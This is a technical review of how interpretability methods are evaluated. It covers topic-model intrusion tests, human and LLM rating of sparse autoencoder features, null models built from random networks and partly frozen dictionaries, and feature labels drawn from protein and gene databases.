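Topic model researchers faced the same question earlier. A topic model finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents. Users read a list of each topic's most probable words and decide what the topic is about, much as a labeller does with a feature's top examples. Developers used to judge these models by how well they predicted unseen text, and often just asserted that the topics were meaningful.

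*Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) introduced the intrusion task to test this assertion. The researchers took the five most probable words of a topic, added a word that was improbable in that topic but probable in another, and asked eight people to find the intruder. One topic about politics had "taxis" among its top five words, and seven of the eight people chose it instead of the real intruder. The researchers compared three kinds of model on newspaper and encyclopedia articles. People did worst on topics from the kind that generally predicted unseen text best.

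Human tests are expensive, so developers looked for a formula that could replace them. The most common choice was normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which measures how often two words occur near each other compared with what chance would give:

$$\mathrm{NPMI}(w_i,w_j) = \frac{\log \dfrac{P(w_i,w_j)}{P(w_i)\,P(w_j)}}{-\log P(w_i,w_j)}$$

Here $P(w_i)$ is the share of short stretches of text that contain word $w_i$, and $P(w_i,w_j)$ is the share that contain both words. The value is 0 if the words occur independently and 1 if they only occur together. A topic's coherence score combines the values for all pairs of its top words. Early studies found that this score correlated with human judgements, and developers largely stopped running human tests.

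Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, reviewed forty papers on neural topic models and found no systematic human evaluation. They also compared two neural models with an older one. One neural model scored clearly highest on NPMI. People did somewhat better on that model's topics in the intrusion task, but rated the older model's topics higher. Across individual topics, the correlation between NPMI and human scores ranged from 0.17 to 0.48, depending on the task and the text used.

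Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026), in *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, found a starker mismatch in articles on the philosophy of science. The model with the highest automated coherence had the lowest intrusion accuracy, 69 per cent, while a model with the second-lowest coherence reached 90 per cent. The margins of error were wide. People did slightly worse when the intruder was similar in meaning to the topic's words, but adjusting for this similarity didn't change the models' order.

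Human scores depend partly on whether people know the words they are judging, so they don't prove that the formula was wrong. Chang and colleagues had to remove proper nouns because their early tests required too much encyclopedic knowledge. Hoyle and colleagues asked people whether they knew the words. For two of the models, over 90 per cent did, compared with 70 per cent for the neural model that NPMI scored highest. That model's human scores rose substantially when the researchers excluded people who didn't know the words.

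Some topics failed even though their words were familiar. One included "bedroom", "bath", "taxes", "broker" and "weeks". Only 23 per cent of people found the intruder, barely above the 17 per cent expected from guessing. The words come from property listings in the *New York Times*, so they are a real pattern in the newspaper, but people don't normally group them together.

Finding the intruder doesn't confirm a label either. In *Objectifying the Subjective*, Hingmire, Li and colleagues (2025) discuss two topics from a survey about immigration. The survey's researchers labelled one as jail followed by deportation and the other as deportation without prison, but the two topics share five of their top words. An intruder would be easy to spot in either topic, even if the labels were swapped. Hingmire and colleagues also studied how people arrive at labels, and concluded that they fix on a few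 striking words and adjust from there.

### When people and language models agree

Paulo and Belrose, of EleutherAI, applied the intrusion task to sparse autoencoder features, which let them score a feature without writing a label. They used four autoencoders trained on different layers of a small language model. Each test had five excerpts of 32 tokens. Four activated the feature at a similar strength, and the fifth, the intruder, activated some other feature but not this one. They marked the active tokens in the four real examples and random tokens in the intruder.

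The two researchers did the task themselves on 105 features. They found the intruder 64 per cent of the time on average, and 78 per cent of the time when the examples came from the strongest activity. They scored above 80 per cent on about a third of the features and below 30 per cent on one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the same task, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the human ones. On a smaller set of 40 features, the two people's scores correlated at 0.87 with each other, and Claude's correlated at 0.86 with one person's and 0.69 with the other's.

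This is good evidence that a language model can stand in for a person on this task. It is weaker evidence that either of them measures the feature correctly, because both may do well on features that match concepts they know. A simple model of the two scores makes the difficulty clear:

$$h = t + u + e_h, \qquad m = t + u + e_m$$

Here $h$ is the person's score and $m$ is the language model's. The term $t$ is how consistent the feature really is, $u$ is how familiar its concept is to both judges, and $e_h$ and $e_m$ are their separate errors. If all these terms are independent and the errors have equal variance, the correlation between the scores is

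$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(t)+\mathrm{Var}(u)}{\mathrm{Var}(t)+\mathrm{Var}(u)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

The part that judges' scores share could come from consistency, familiarity or both, and the value would still be 0.83. If it all came from consistency, each judge's score would correlate with the feature's true consistency at $\sqrt{0.83} \approx 0.91$. If half came from familiarity, that correlation would be $\sqrt{0.415} \approx 0.64$. Paulo and Belrose's design can't distinguish these cases, and the topic-model results suggest that familiarity matters.

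One paper found that people usually scored features higher than Claude did, and treats this as good news because it suggests language models aren't finding convoluted patterns that people would miss. But a network might well use such patterns, and then people and Claude would both give a real feature a low score.

Shared knowledge is less of a problem for high scores. Two judges who know the same concepts still can't reliably find the intruder unless something separates it from the other excerpts. They could be relying on a shortcut, since randomly marked tokens may look odd in themselves. If they aren't, a high score is decent evidence that the examples have something in common, while a low score is weak evidence that they don't.

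Agreement between raters doesn't show that a description is correct. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers rated the plausibility of descriptions for 40 features without seeing the scores from an automated system. One researcher's pass or fail decisions matched the system's on 38 features, and the other's matched on 37. The paper rightly presents this as agreement about plausibility, because both researchers and the system could favour the same familiar but wrong description.

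### The case for human checks

People do catch incoherent features, which is the best argument for asking them. The crowdworkers in *Sparse Feature Circuits* clearly preferred autoencoder features to neurons, and the BERT annotators agreed on a pattern far more often for top examples than for random sentences. People are also the intended users of feature labels. If nobody can make sense of a feature, a label won't help anyone inspect or correct the network, even if the feature is real. Zimmermann and colleagues accordingly treat interpretability as meaningful only in relation to people.

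This supports using human checks to find out whether a description is useful to a reader, but it doesn't show that the description is true of the network. Sometimes the usefulness depends on the truth. Tian and colleagues give the example of a feature that seems to detect harmful requests. A reader might find its examples clear, but the feature would be a poor tool for screening requests if it didn't activate on many harmful ones.

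### Blinding and null features

Two easy changes would make ratings more informative. The first is blinding, or hiding where a feature came from so that raters can't favour their own method. The raters in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* saw features in random order and, with one exception caused by a technical problem, didn't know which autoencoder or layer they came from. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), two of the researchers rated their own features. They warn that they may have been overconfident about some and missed more abstract patterns in others. Blinding would help with favouritism, but it wouldn't help raters notice the patterns they missed.

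The second change is to mix in null features, whose examples have no real connection, and measure how often raters approve of them. Hoyle and colleagues added 16 deliberately bad topics to their rating task. Tian and colleagues mixed texts written for unrelated features with genuine examples. Their raters judged all 16 unrelated texts "unrelated" or "weakly related", and 96 per cent of the genuine examples "indistinguishable" or "closely related".

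The null features also make it possible to correct the result. If raters approve of a share $g$ of the features under test, a share $s$ of features known to be coherent and a share $b$ of null features, then the estimated share of coherent features is

$$\frac{g-b}{s-b}$$

Suppose raters approve of 70 per cent of the features under test and 95 per cent of the coherent ones. The estimated share of coherent features is about 60 per cent if raters also approve of a third of the null features, as single annotators did with random sentences in the BERT study, and 72 per cent if they approve of only 5 per cent of them. The estimate needs a reasonable number of null features, because even if raters correctly reject all 16 in a sample, their true error rate on null features could be as high as 17 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence).

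The choice of null feature matters too. Sets of random sentences show how readily people see patterns in unrelated text, but they would not have exposed the illusion in BERT, where both annotators saw patterns in the top examples for 27 of 33 random directions. Exposing that illusion requires stricter null features, built from the top examples for random directions or for features of a network with random weights.

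## Do random networks and random dictionaries also yield features that look meaningful?

There is a precedent for this kind of test in work on image classifiers. A saliency map highlights the parts of a picture that supposedly led a classifier to its answer, and researchers often judged these maps by eye. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained classifiers with random ones, layer by layer, and made the maps again. Maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed, but maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM barely did, even when no trained weights were left. The maps from these last two methods looked much like the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use a classifier. They had looked sensible because they traced the outline of the object.

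### Language models with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran the equivalent test on sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia, a family of public language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and trained autoencoders on five versions of each size. The versions differ in their embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the network's input) and in the weights of the later layers.

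| Version | Embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | Learned | Random |
| Re-randomised throughout | Random | Random |
| Step 0 | Random | Random, as saved before training began |
| Control | Fresh noise at every token | Learned |

The re-randomised versions use new weights drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix. This keeps the weights at a realistic scale, which the step 0 version does not. In all three random versions, a token has the same embedding wherever it occurs. In the control, a word such as "record" enters the network as a different random vector each time, so the activations contain no information about the text.

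The researchers sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the labels and scored them, mainly by fuzzing. In the largest Pythia model, the results for the trained network and the three random ones overlapped, while the control's AUROC was close to 0.5, the level expected by chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest model. Training the autoencoders on ten times as much text, or changing the size of the dictionary, produced similar results.

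Heap and colleagues also published entropy figures and scores for two randomly chosen features per layer of the largest model. Across the first four layers they sampled, the average score was 0.92 for the trained network, 0.83 for the re-randomised one with learned embeddings, and 0.51 for the control. With only eight features per version, the gap between the trained and re-randomised networks could easily be chance, but both scored far above the control.

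Some of the published labels are wrong but still score well. One feature of a random network is active on the word "hand". Its label, "References to physical body parts or objects held in the hand", scored 0.917, although three of the five printed examples use the phrase "on the other hand". Another feature of the same network is active on the ending of words like "haunted" and "undaunted", but its label is about the token "ol" and scored 0.926. In the trained network, a feature is active on names like Kreikas and Krieger, but its label is about words starting with "Re", often indicating repetition or return, and scored 0.961. The labeller may have seen examples other than the five in print. Even so, labels like these should not score above 0.9 on a test that depends on their content, and they add to the doubts that Chen's mark-counting rule raised about fuzzing.

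The score was also insensitive to the quality of the dictionary. The researchers trained a deliberately poor autoencoder on a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, giving it a tiny dictionary and only four active features per token. Its reconstructions were clearly worse, but its labels scored about as well as before.

### What token entropy adds

Heap and colleagues expected the features of random networks to be simpler, and looked for a way to measure this. Their measure is the entropy of a feature's activity over different tokens. Take the examples on which the feature is most active, add up its activity on each distinct token $t$, and divide by the total to get a share $p_t$. The entropy, up to a choice of scale, is

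$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

A feature that is active only on the token "record" has $p_t = 1$ for that token and an entropy of 0. A feature whose activity is spread equally over eight tokens has an entropy of $\log 8$, and the entropy rises as the activity spreads further.

In the trained networks, entropy rose from the early layers to the later ones. In the random networks it was generally lower and did not rise, which means most of their features respond to only one or a few tokens. The published samples from the trained network have the same rise, with average entropy going from 0.14 in the first four sampled layers to 0.52 in the last four. The average score falls from 0.92 to 0.79 over the same layers, so the features that are probably most interesting score lowest on the usual metric.

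Entropy alone doesn't measure meaning. The control's features had consistently high entropy but were active on a jumble of tokens that no label could describe. Entropy is useful when combined with the score. In random networks, features with higher entropy tended to have lower scores. Only the trained networks had features with both high entropy and high scores, such as one that is active on fragments of surnames in passages about Lena Dunham, Angelina Jolie and Olivia Colman (entropy 0.639, score 0.900).

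An average score hides this difference. Suppose half of a trained network's features respond to single tokens and score 0.95, while the other half respond to something more complex and score 0.75. Three quarters of a random network's features might respond to single tokens and also score 0.95, while the rest respond to nothing coherent and score 0.55. Both networks would average 0.85. Comparing features of similar entropy would show that the trained network scores much higher on the high-entropy ones.

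However, a learned feature can have low entropy, and a feature that is merely active on every capitalised word would have high entropy and so count as complex by this measure. Heap and colleagues accept that entropy is only an indirect measure of how abstract a feature is, and they do not argue that autoencoders find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones.

### Why would a random network have sparse features?

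Heap and colleagues suggest two explanations. The first is that text is already sparse, because any given word or topic is absent most of the time, and random layers preserve this. Suppose the input to a layer is $\mathbf{x} = D\mathbf{z} + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$, where $\mathbf{z}$ is a long list of mostly zero activities, the columns of $D$ are the directions that go with them, and $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$ is a little noise. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

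$$W\mathbf{x} = (WD)\mathbf{z} + W\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$$

The layer changes the directions from $D$ to $WD$ but leaves the sparse activities $\mathbf{z}$ the same. Researchers can therefore use an autoencoder to look for these activities after the layer as well as before it, whether $W$ is learned or random. A real layer also contains steps missing from this equation, but a small simulation with such a step gave a similar result.

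The second explanation is that random networks make their inputs sparser. The researchers generated artificial data from 512 known features in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time, and compared it with Gaussian noise. Autoencoders could describe the original artificial data with far fewer active features than they needed for the noise. The difference was slight after both had passed through a small random network, which suggests that the network produces a good deal of sparsity whatever its input. Word vectors from a standard collection also became easier to describe with few active features after passing through a random network.

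The researchers leave open which explanation matters more. Both could account for good reconstruction, but only the first readily accounts for good labels, because a label has to predict a feature's activity from text, and sparsity that a network creates out of noise has no connection with text. Single-token features fit the first explanation well. Every occurrence of "record" starts from the same vector, even in a network with random embeddings, and a random layer will usually keep different vectors distinct.

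### One-layer models and board games

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues randomized their one-layer model by shuffling the entries of each weight matrix, then trained a new dictionary on the result. Many of its features responded to a single token, such as "span", "file" or "nature". Others were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of familiar contexts like computer code, and the researchers could not make much sense of these. They concluded that training had given the original model a richer structure than the text alone would.

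Heap and colleagues cite this study as one in which auto-interpretability scores did distinguish trained from random networks. But in the study's appendix, the shuffled model's features had a higher median score than the trained model's. This was again because the shuffled model had more single-token features, which were easier to score. Among the remaining features, the trained model's scored higher, and the shuffled model's scored about as well as ordinary neurons that respond to several unrelated things.

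Two other measures did favour the trained model. Human raters scored its features higher, though partly because the rating scheme gave points for sensible effects on the output, which a shuffled model can't have. Bricken and colleagues also had a language model use each label to guess which next tokens the feature made more likely. The median accuracy was 0.74 for the trained model and 0.5, the chance level, for the shuffled one. The two studies therefore disagree less than they seem to. Both found that automated scores based on activity could fail to distinguish a trained network from a random one, and that another measure could tell them apart.

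Chess provides a clearer contrast. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) studies small language models that predict the next move in chess or Othello from a list of earlier moves. The models are never given the board, but the researchers can work out the position from the moves. They could therefore list properties to look for, such as "there is a knight on f3". Chess has 768 of these, one for each of the 12 kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares.

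The comparison uses two measures, coverage and board reconstruction. Coverage takes the highest F1 score that any feature achieves in detecting each property and averages these scores over all properties. Board reconstruction finds features that indicate a property with a precision of at least 0.95 in 1,000 games, then measures how well these features recover the positions in another 1,000 games. The table shows the best results for autoencoders on a random and a trained network, along with results for linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the network's activations with the correct answers.

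| | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, random network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe, trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Heap and colleagues attribute the difference from their own results to the data, arguing that a concept in language tends to be absent most of the time, whereas a useful concept in chess need not be rare. The measure probably matters at least as much. A knight's position depends on the whole game so far, so a feature that responds to a single token of the move list reveals little about it. Karvonen and colleagues had also fixed the list of properties before looking at any features, so no labeller could fit a description to whatever a feature did. They did not calculate auto-interpretability scores, and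 features of the random chess network might well have earned high ones with labels like "the letter N". A drawback of the list is that it contains only properties the researchers thought of.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found something similar when it repeated the randomisation test on tasks where each picture contained several objects but only one determined the right answer. Guided Backpropagation now passed, because its maps highlighted the relevant object for the trained classifier and looked different for a random classifier. The outcome of a randomisation test therefore depends on whether the task requires something that isn't already obvious in the raw input, and responding to the word "hand" requires very little of that kind.

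### Known features that autoencoders miss

Scoring a random network shows whether the score depends on what the network learned. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested how much the score depends on what the dictionary learned. (Three of them also built the sparse language model described in the section on automated labels.) The team started with artificial data, so that they would know the true features. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as those features, and made each data point by adding about 20 of them with varying strengths. They then trained four kinds of autoencoder, each with 3,200 features and a target of 20 active at a time, to match the data.

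They measured reconstruction by explained variance, the share of the variation in the data that the autoencoder reproduces. They counted a true feature as recovered if some learned direction had a cosine similarity of more than 0.8 with it. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.

When all true features were equally common, the TopK architecture, which allows a fixed number of active features per data point, recovered 99.9 per cent of them. The other three (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) recovered almost none, although they explained about 67 per cent of the variance. BatchTopK found 3 out of 3,200. In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times as common as others. All four architectures then explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the others only 7 to 9 per cent.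 Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

The low share of recovered features is less surprising given how the data were made. The probability that feature $i$ is active was drawn evenly on a logarithmic scale from $p_{\min} = 10^{-5.5}$ to $p_{\max} = 10^{-1.2}$. The features more common than some cut-off $p_c$ then account for this share of all activity:

$$\frac{p_{\max} - p_c}{p_{\max} - p_{\min}}$$

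This comes to about 55 per cent for the most common 8 per cent of features, and nearly 99 per cent for the most common 43 per cent. An autoencoder that finds only the common features therefore captures most of what happens in the data, and a training objective that rewards reconstruction does little to make it learn the rest. This is still a serious failing for anyone looking for a rare feature, such as one for deception. It also means that good reconstruction is not evidence that a dictionary is complete.

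The artificial features were independent of each other, unlike those of real text. On a separate benchmark with correlated features, TopK again recovered true directions best of the four. That advantage did not carry over to a real language model, where partly random versions of TopK also came close to the trained one.

### Dictionaries with random parts

For the main experiment, Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a language model with 2,304 numbers in each activation vector. Each dictionary had 73,728 features, with about 160 active at a time in the comparisons below. Besides the fully trained autoencoder, they built three baselines in which some parts could not learn, or could learn only a little:

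- In the frozen decoder, every feature has a fixed random direction. The encoder, which determines when a feature is active, learns as usual.
- In the frozen encoder, the weights that determine when a feature is active are random. The autoencoder learns only a threshold for activity and the directions used for reconstruction.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, each direction starts at random and can move, but its cosine similarity with the starting point must stay at 0.8 or above. The encoder learns as usual.

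The comparison used common tests of autoencoders. Sparse probing selects the features whose activity best separates texts with and without some property, such as positive sentiment, and measures how accurately they classify texts, where guessing scores 0.5. Causal editing replaces some of one subject's features with another's to change one fact without changing others. For example, replacing some of the features for Paris with those for Tokyo is meant to make the model say that Paris is in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

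These are the results for BatchTopK, averaged over three training runs:

| | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.852 | 0.785 | 0.570 | 0.475 |
| Sparse probing, one feature | 0.721 | 0.659 | 0.692 | 0.638 |
| Sparse probing, five features | 0.849 | 0.723 | 0.797 | 0.731 |
| Causal editing | 0.720 | 0.728 | 0.554 | 0.641 |

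The interpretability test had GPT-4o-mini label 200 features from each dictionary and then sort 100 passages per feature, half in which the feature was active and half chosen at random from those in which it was silent. Accuracy averaged 0.90 for the fully trained dictionary and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one.

The paper's abstract reports that the baselines "match fully-trained SAEs" in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). But no single baseline achieves all three scores. The interpretability and editing scores come from the soft-frozen decoder, which gets 0.66 on probing. The probing score comes from the frozen decoder, which gets 0.55 on editing.

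"Match" is also too strong for many of the individual comparisons. Korznikov and colleagues compared a trained dictionary with a partly random one in 30 pairs, across two architectures and three layers in two language models. The trained dictionary was significantly better on explained variance in all 30 pairs, on probing in 21 and on editing in 20. The remaining comparisons had only three runs each, so they are weak evidence that the dictionaries are equally good.

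The editing scores from the other two layers add little, because the fully trained dictionaries hardly work there and a baseline can come close to them without achieving much. An edit that changes nothing would score about 0.5, since it never alters the intended fact and always preserves the others. In those layers the trained dictionaries scored between 0.51 and 0.53 and the baselines between 0.48 and 0.52. One baseline scored 0.485 even though it had failed to train, with an explained variance of 0.000. Layer 12 of Gemma is the only informative case, and there the frozen decoder scored only 0.05 above an edit that changes nothing, compared with 0.22 for the trained dictionary.

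In probing tests, a single feature from the frozen decoder classifies texts almost as well as one from the trained dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of features, some will correlate with any given property by chance, so picking the best one inflates every dictionary's score. The trained dictionary has a clearer lead when the test uses five features.

### Which baseline is random where it matters?

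The encoder determines when a feature is active, which is what a label has to predict. The encoder can still learn with either a frozen or a soft-frozen decoder. A high interpretability score for either therefore shows that labels can do well when the decoder directions are restricted, but not that they do well when the features' activity is random.

The frozen encoder is the relevant baseline for that question, and its features were much less interpretable. Only about 30 per cent scored above 0.7, on a test where guessing gives 0.5 and the trained dictionary averaged 0.90. The clustering of similar sentences that made random directions in BERT look meaningful could explain the features that did score above 0.7, because each is active when a trained network's activations lie unusually far along a random direction. The test is also easier because the passages where a feature is silent are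 chosen at random.

The soft-frozen decoder is less random than its name suggests. Let $\mathbf{u}$ be a feature's starting direction and $\mathbf{t}$ a meaningful direction at right angles to it, both of length 1. The rule allows the feature to move to

$$\mathbf{d} = 0.8\,\mathbf{u} + 0.6\,\mathbf{t}$$

This direction has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the start, as required, and 0.6 with the target. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about $1/\sqrt{2304} \approx 0.02$, positive or negative. The feature can therefore start out unrelated to the target and end up with a cosine similarity to it about thirty times larger than is typical by chance.

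Korznikov and colleagues argue that a soft-frozen dictionary almost certainly can't represent a given meaningful direction, because they calculate that the probability of the direction lying within reach of any of the 73,728 starting points is less than $10^{-315}$. This is correct for an exact match, but a feature with a cosine similarity of 0.6 to the target direction can still respond to it and change the model's output in roughly the right way, even though the feature would fail the artificial test's 0.8 standard.

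Their own results for stricter limits help to settle how much this freedom matters. The table adds the largest possible similarity with a target at right angles to the start. The top row is the frozen decoder with directions drawn evenly from all possible ones, as in the soft-frozen versions. (The frozen decoder in the earlier table did better at reconstruction because its random directions followed the spread of the real activations.)

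| Minimum similarity with start | Largest similarity with target | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |

The soft-frozen decoder's limit of 0.95 lets a direction turn by at most 18 degrees, yet this recovers about three quarters of the difference in editing score between the frozen and the fully trained dictionary, and more than half of the difference in explained variance. Small learned movements evidently matter a lot, so the soft-frozen decoder's good editing score is poor evidence that random directions are enough. Probing scores show no such pattern, which suggests that they depend mostly on the encoder.

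The results do support another of the researchers' suggestions, that autoencoders may achieve much of their performance without moving far from where they started. One fully trained autoencoder had reached an explained variance of 0.80 after 5 per cent of training, close to its final 0.86, while most of its directions had hardly moved. If the final directions depend heavily on the random start, it is risky to treat each one as a unit that the language model uses. Korznikov and colleagues use their findings to criticise how researchers evaluate autoencoders, but do not conclude that autoencoders are useless.

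### What each null model removes

These experiments all involve randomness, but they remove different things, so a high score means something different in each case:

| Null model | What it removes | What it leaves in place | What a high score would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random or shuffled weights | The network's learning | The text, consistent tokens, a trained dictionary | The score doesn't require a trained network |
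| Fresh noise for every token | The link between token and input | Trained layers, a trained dictionary | The scoring test itself is faulty |
| Frozen encoder | The dictionary's learning of when features are active | The trained network, learned thresholds and directions | Random projections of a trained network are enough |
| Frozen decoder | The dictionary's learning of directions | The trained network, a learned encoder | The score doesn't depend on the directions |
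| Soft-frozen decoder | Large changes of direction | The trained network, a learned encoder, small changes of direction | Small changes are enough |

A network with random weights is the right null model for testing whether a trained network learned a feature. It is a poor one for testing whether a label is correct, because a random network can have a feature for the word "record", and the label "the word record" would then be true. The same null model can be used for networks trained on proteins, where the labels come from biological databases instead of a language model.

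The noise control mainly checks the scoring procedure. No label can predict activity that is unrelated to the text, so a score well above chance would mean that something other than the label revealed the answer. Heap and colleagues' control did not score well above chance on average. But it can't rule out that other clues raise the scores of features that do follow the text, and the label about "Re" suggests that this can happen.

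Adebayo and colleagues also used a null model that has no counterpart in these autoencoder studies. They shuffled the labels in the training data, so that a picture of a shoe might be labelled a shirt, and trained a new classifier until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. That network's weights are no longer random, but it can't have learned the real relation between pictures and labels. The equivalent for a language model would be to train it on text with the words in scrambled order. It would still learn which words are common, so its features would make a stricter comparison than those of a network that has learned nothing. The drawback is that training a new model takes far more computing than randomising the weights of an existing one.

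With any null model, the difference between the real and null scores is more informative than the real score alone. The soft-frozen decoder's 0.02 difference in average score is hard to interpret because Korznikov and colleagues measured interpretability in a single run, and such scores are known to be noisy. Comparing whole distributions would help, especially among features with similar token entropy and rates of activity, because single-token features can otherwise account for most of both averages.

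## What happens when the features of biological models are labelled from gene and protein databases?

Researchers have also trained sparse autoencoders on models of proteins and cells. People can't read a protein the way they read a sentence, so the labels for these features often come from databases such as the Gene Ontology. Because the labels are the databases' own annotations, bias in the annotations can directly affect how the features are interpreted.

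### Matching features to the parts of proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns by predicting hidden amino acids from the rest of the chain. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained autoencoders on all six layers of ESM-2-8M, a small protein language model, with 10,240 features per layer. They compared the features with Swiss-Prot, a database in which curators mark the parts of each protein, such as binding sites and domains (sections of the chain with their own structure or function). The database lists the positions where each of the 433 concepts they used occurs, so they could treat a feature as a detector for a concept and calculate its F1 score.

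The ordinary F1 score penalises features that are more specific than the annotations. One feature is active on just two positions in each tyrosine recombinase domain, which is hundreds of amino acids long. Its precision is perfect, but its recall is only 0.011. Simon and Zou therefore count precision by position and recall by domain:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{active positions inside the concept}}{\text{all active positions}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{domains with an active position}}{\text{all domains}}$$

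With this change, the feature's recall is 1. A feature counted as matching a concept if its F1 score was above 0.5 on one set of 25,000 proteins and again on another. The best layer had 2,548 matching features, whereas no layer had more than 46 matching neurons.

Simon and Zou also shuffled the model's weights and trained new autoencoders on the shuffled model. None of the new features matched a Swiss-Prot concept, but hundreds each matched a single type of amino acid, resembling the single-token features of random language models. The Swiss-Prot score separates the trained network from the random one because most Swiss-Prot concepts depend on the surrounding sequence. The score also depends on the size of the network. In *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025) matched 233 of 476 concepts in a model with 3 billion weights,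 compared with 72 or 95 in the 8-million-weight model, using dictionaries of the same size.

However, the score also depends on what curators have recorded. Suppose a feature detects a motif perfectly, but Swiss-Prot marks only a share $c$ of the places where the motif occurs. Recall is 1 and precision is $c$, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2c}{1+c}$$

This equals 0.5 when $c$ is one third. A perfect detector would therefore fail the test if curators had marked less than a third of the motif's occurrences. Simon and Zou found that a feature for the "Nudix box" motif was strongly active on one protein without that annotation, and another database, InterPro, confirmed that the protein contains the motif. They also left out concepts with few annotated examples, so a feature for a rarely annotated concept could not get the right label.

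Swiss-Prot concepts labelled fewer than 20 per cent of the features across layers. To describe more of them, Simon and Zou gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the database records of proteins that activated a feature to different degrees. Claude wrote a description of the feature, then used it to predict the feature's highest activity in other proteins, with a median correlation of 0.72. But in both steps Claude had each protein's record, including its name, family and known functions, so the score partly measures how well the database describes the proteins. One feature that scored lower responds to a structural motif that Swiss-Prot does not annotate.

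A match can also fail to generalise. Researchers had linked one feature of Evo 2, a language model for DNA, to prophages, which are viruses that have inserted themselves into bacterial genomes. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for detecting prophages, tested the feature on new genomes. It marked the prophages cleanly in some genomes, but in others it was noisy or active outside them. Its average score was 0.636 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, compared with 0.680 for a classifier built on the same model.

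### An atlas labelled by enrichment tests

Single-cell models learn from measurements of gene activity in individual cells. Researchers can label a feature of such a model by running an enrichment test on the genes that activate it most. Kendiukhov (2026) did this for every layer of two models, Geneformer and scGPT, in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*. The resulting atlas has 82,525 features for Geneformer and 24,527 for scGPT.

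Kendiukhov took the 20 genes with the highest average activity for each feature and used Fisher's exact test to compare them with five databases. The Gene Ontology, KEGG and Reactome list gene functions and pathways, STRING lists protein interactions, and TRRUST lists which transcription factors (proteins that turn genes up or down) control which genes. At a false discovery rate of 5 per cent, 52.4 per cent of Geneformer's features and 31.0 per cent of scGPT's had at least one significant annotation. Geneformer's annotated features had about eight annotations each.

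The methods section does not specify a background gene list. The paper also has no null model matched on gene expression or on the number of annotations per gene, and it reports no annotation rate for random gene lists, an untrained dictionary or a random network. It is therefore unclear how much of the 52.4 per cent would remain with these controls.

The background list matters because the Geneformer features came from a single leukaemia cell line, K562, and a feature can only be active on genes those cells express. Suppose a term has 200 members among 20,000 genes, and three of them are in a feature's top 20. Against the whole genome, $p$ is about 0.001. If only 6,000 genes appear in the data and 150 of them belong to the term, $p$ against that smaller background is about 0.013. The scGPT features came from immune, kidney and lung cells, so the difference between the two annotation rates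 may partly reflect the cells rather than the models.

*Do single-cell foundation models need 512 dimensions for one number?* (Zhang, Yang and Li, 2026) shows why a control for expression is needed. The researchers trained their own single-cell model and found that they could approximate much of what it predicted with an offset for each gene and three numbers for each cell. The most important of these numbers reflected how many genes the measurement had detected. They then tested the genes that responded most to these numbers for enrichment in 1,801 gene sets, and found none after controlling for how abundant each gene was and how often it was detected. This analysis did not use sparse autoencoder features, so it doesn't show that the atlas's labels would disappear under the same control.

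Claye, Marschall and colleagues used a partial remedy in *Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-cell RNA-seq Foundation Models* (2025). They took a cell that activated a feature and a similar cell that did not, replaced one gene's value at a time in the first cell with the value from the second, and ranked genes by how much the feature's activity fell. A gene equally active in both cells gets no credit, which should remove much of the effect of tissue. But an enrichment test on this ranking can still favour heavily annotated genes.

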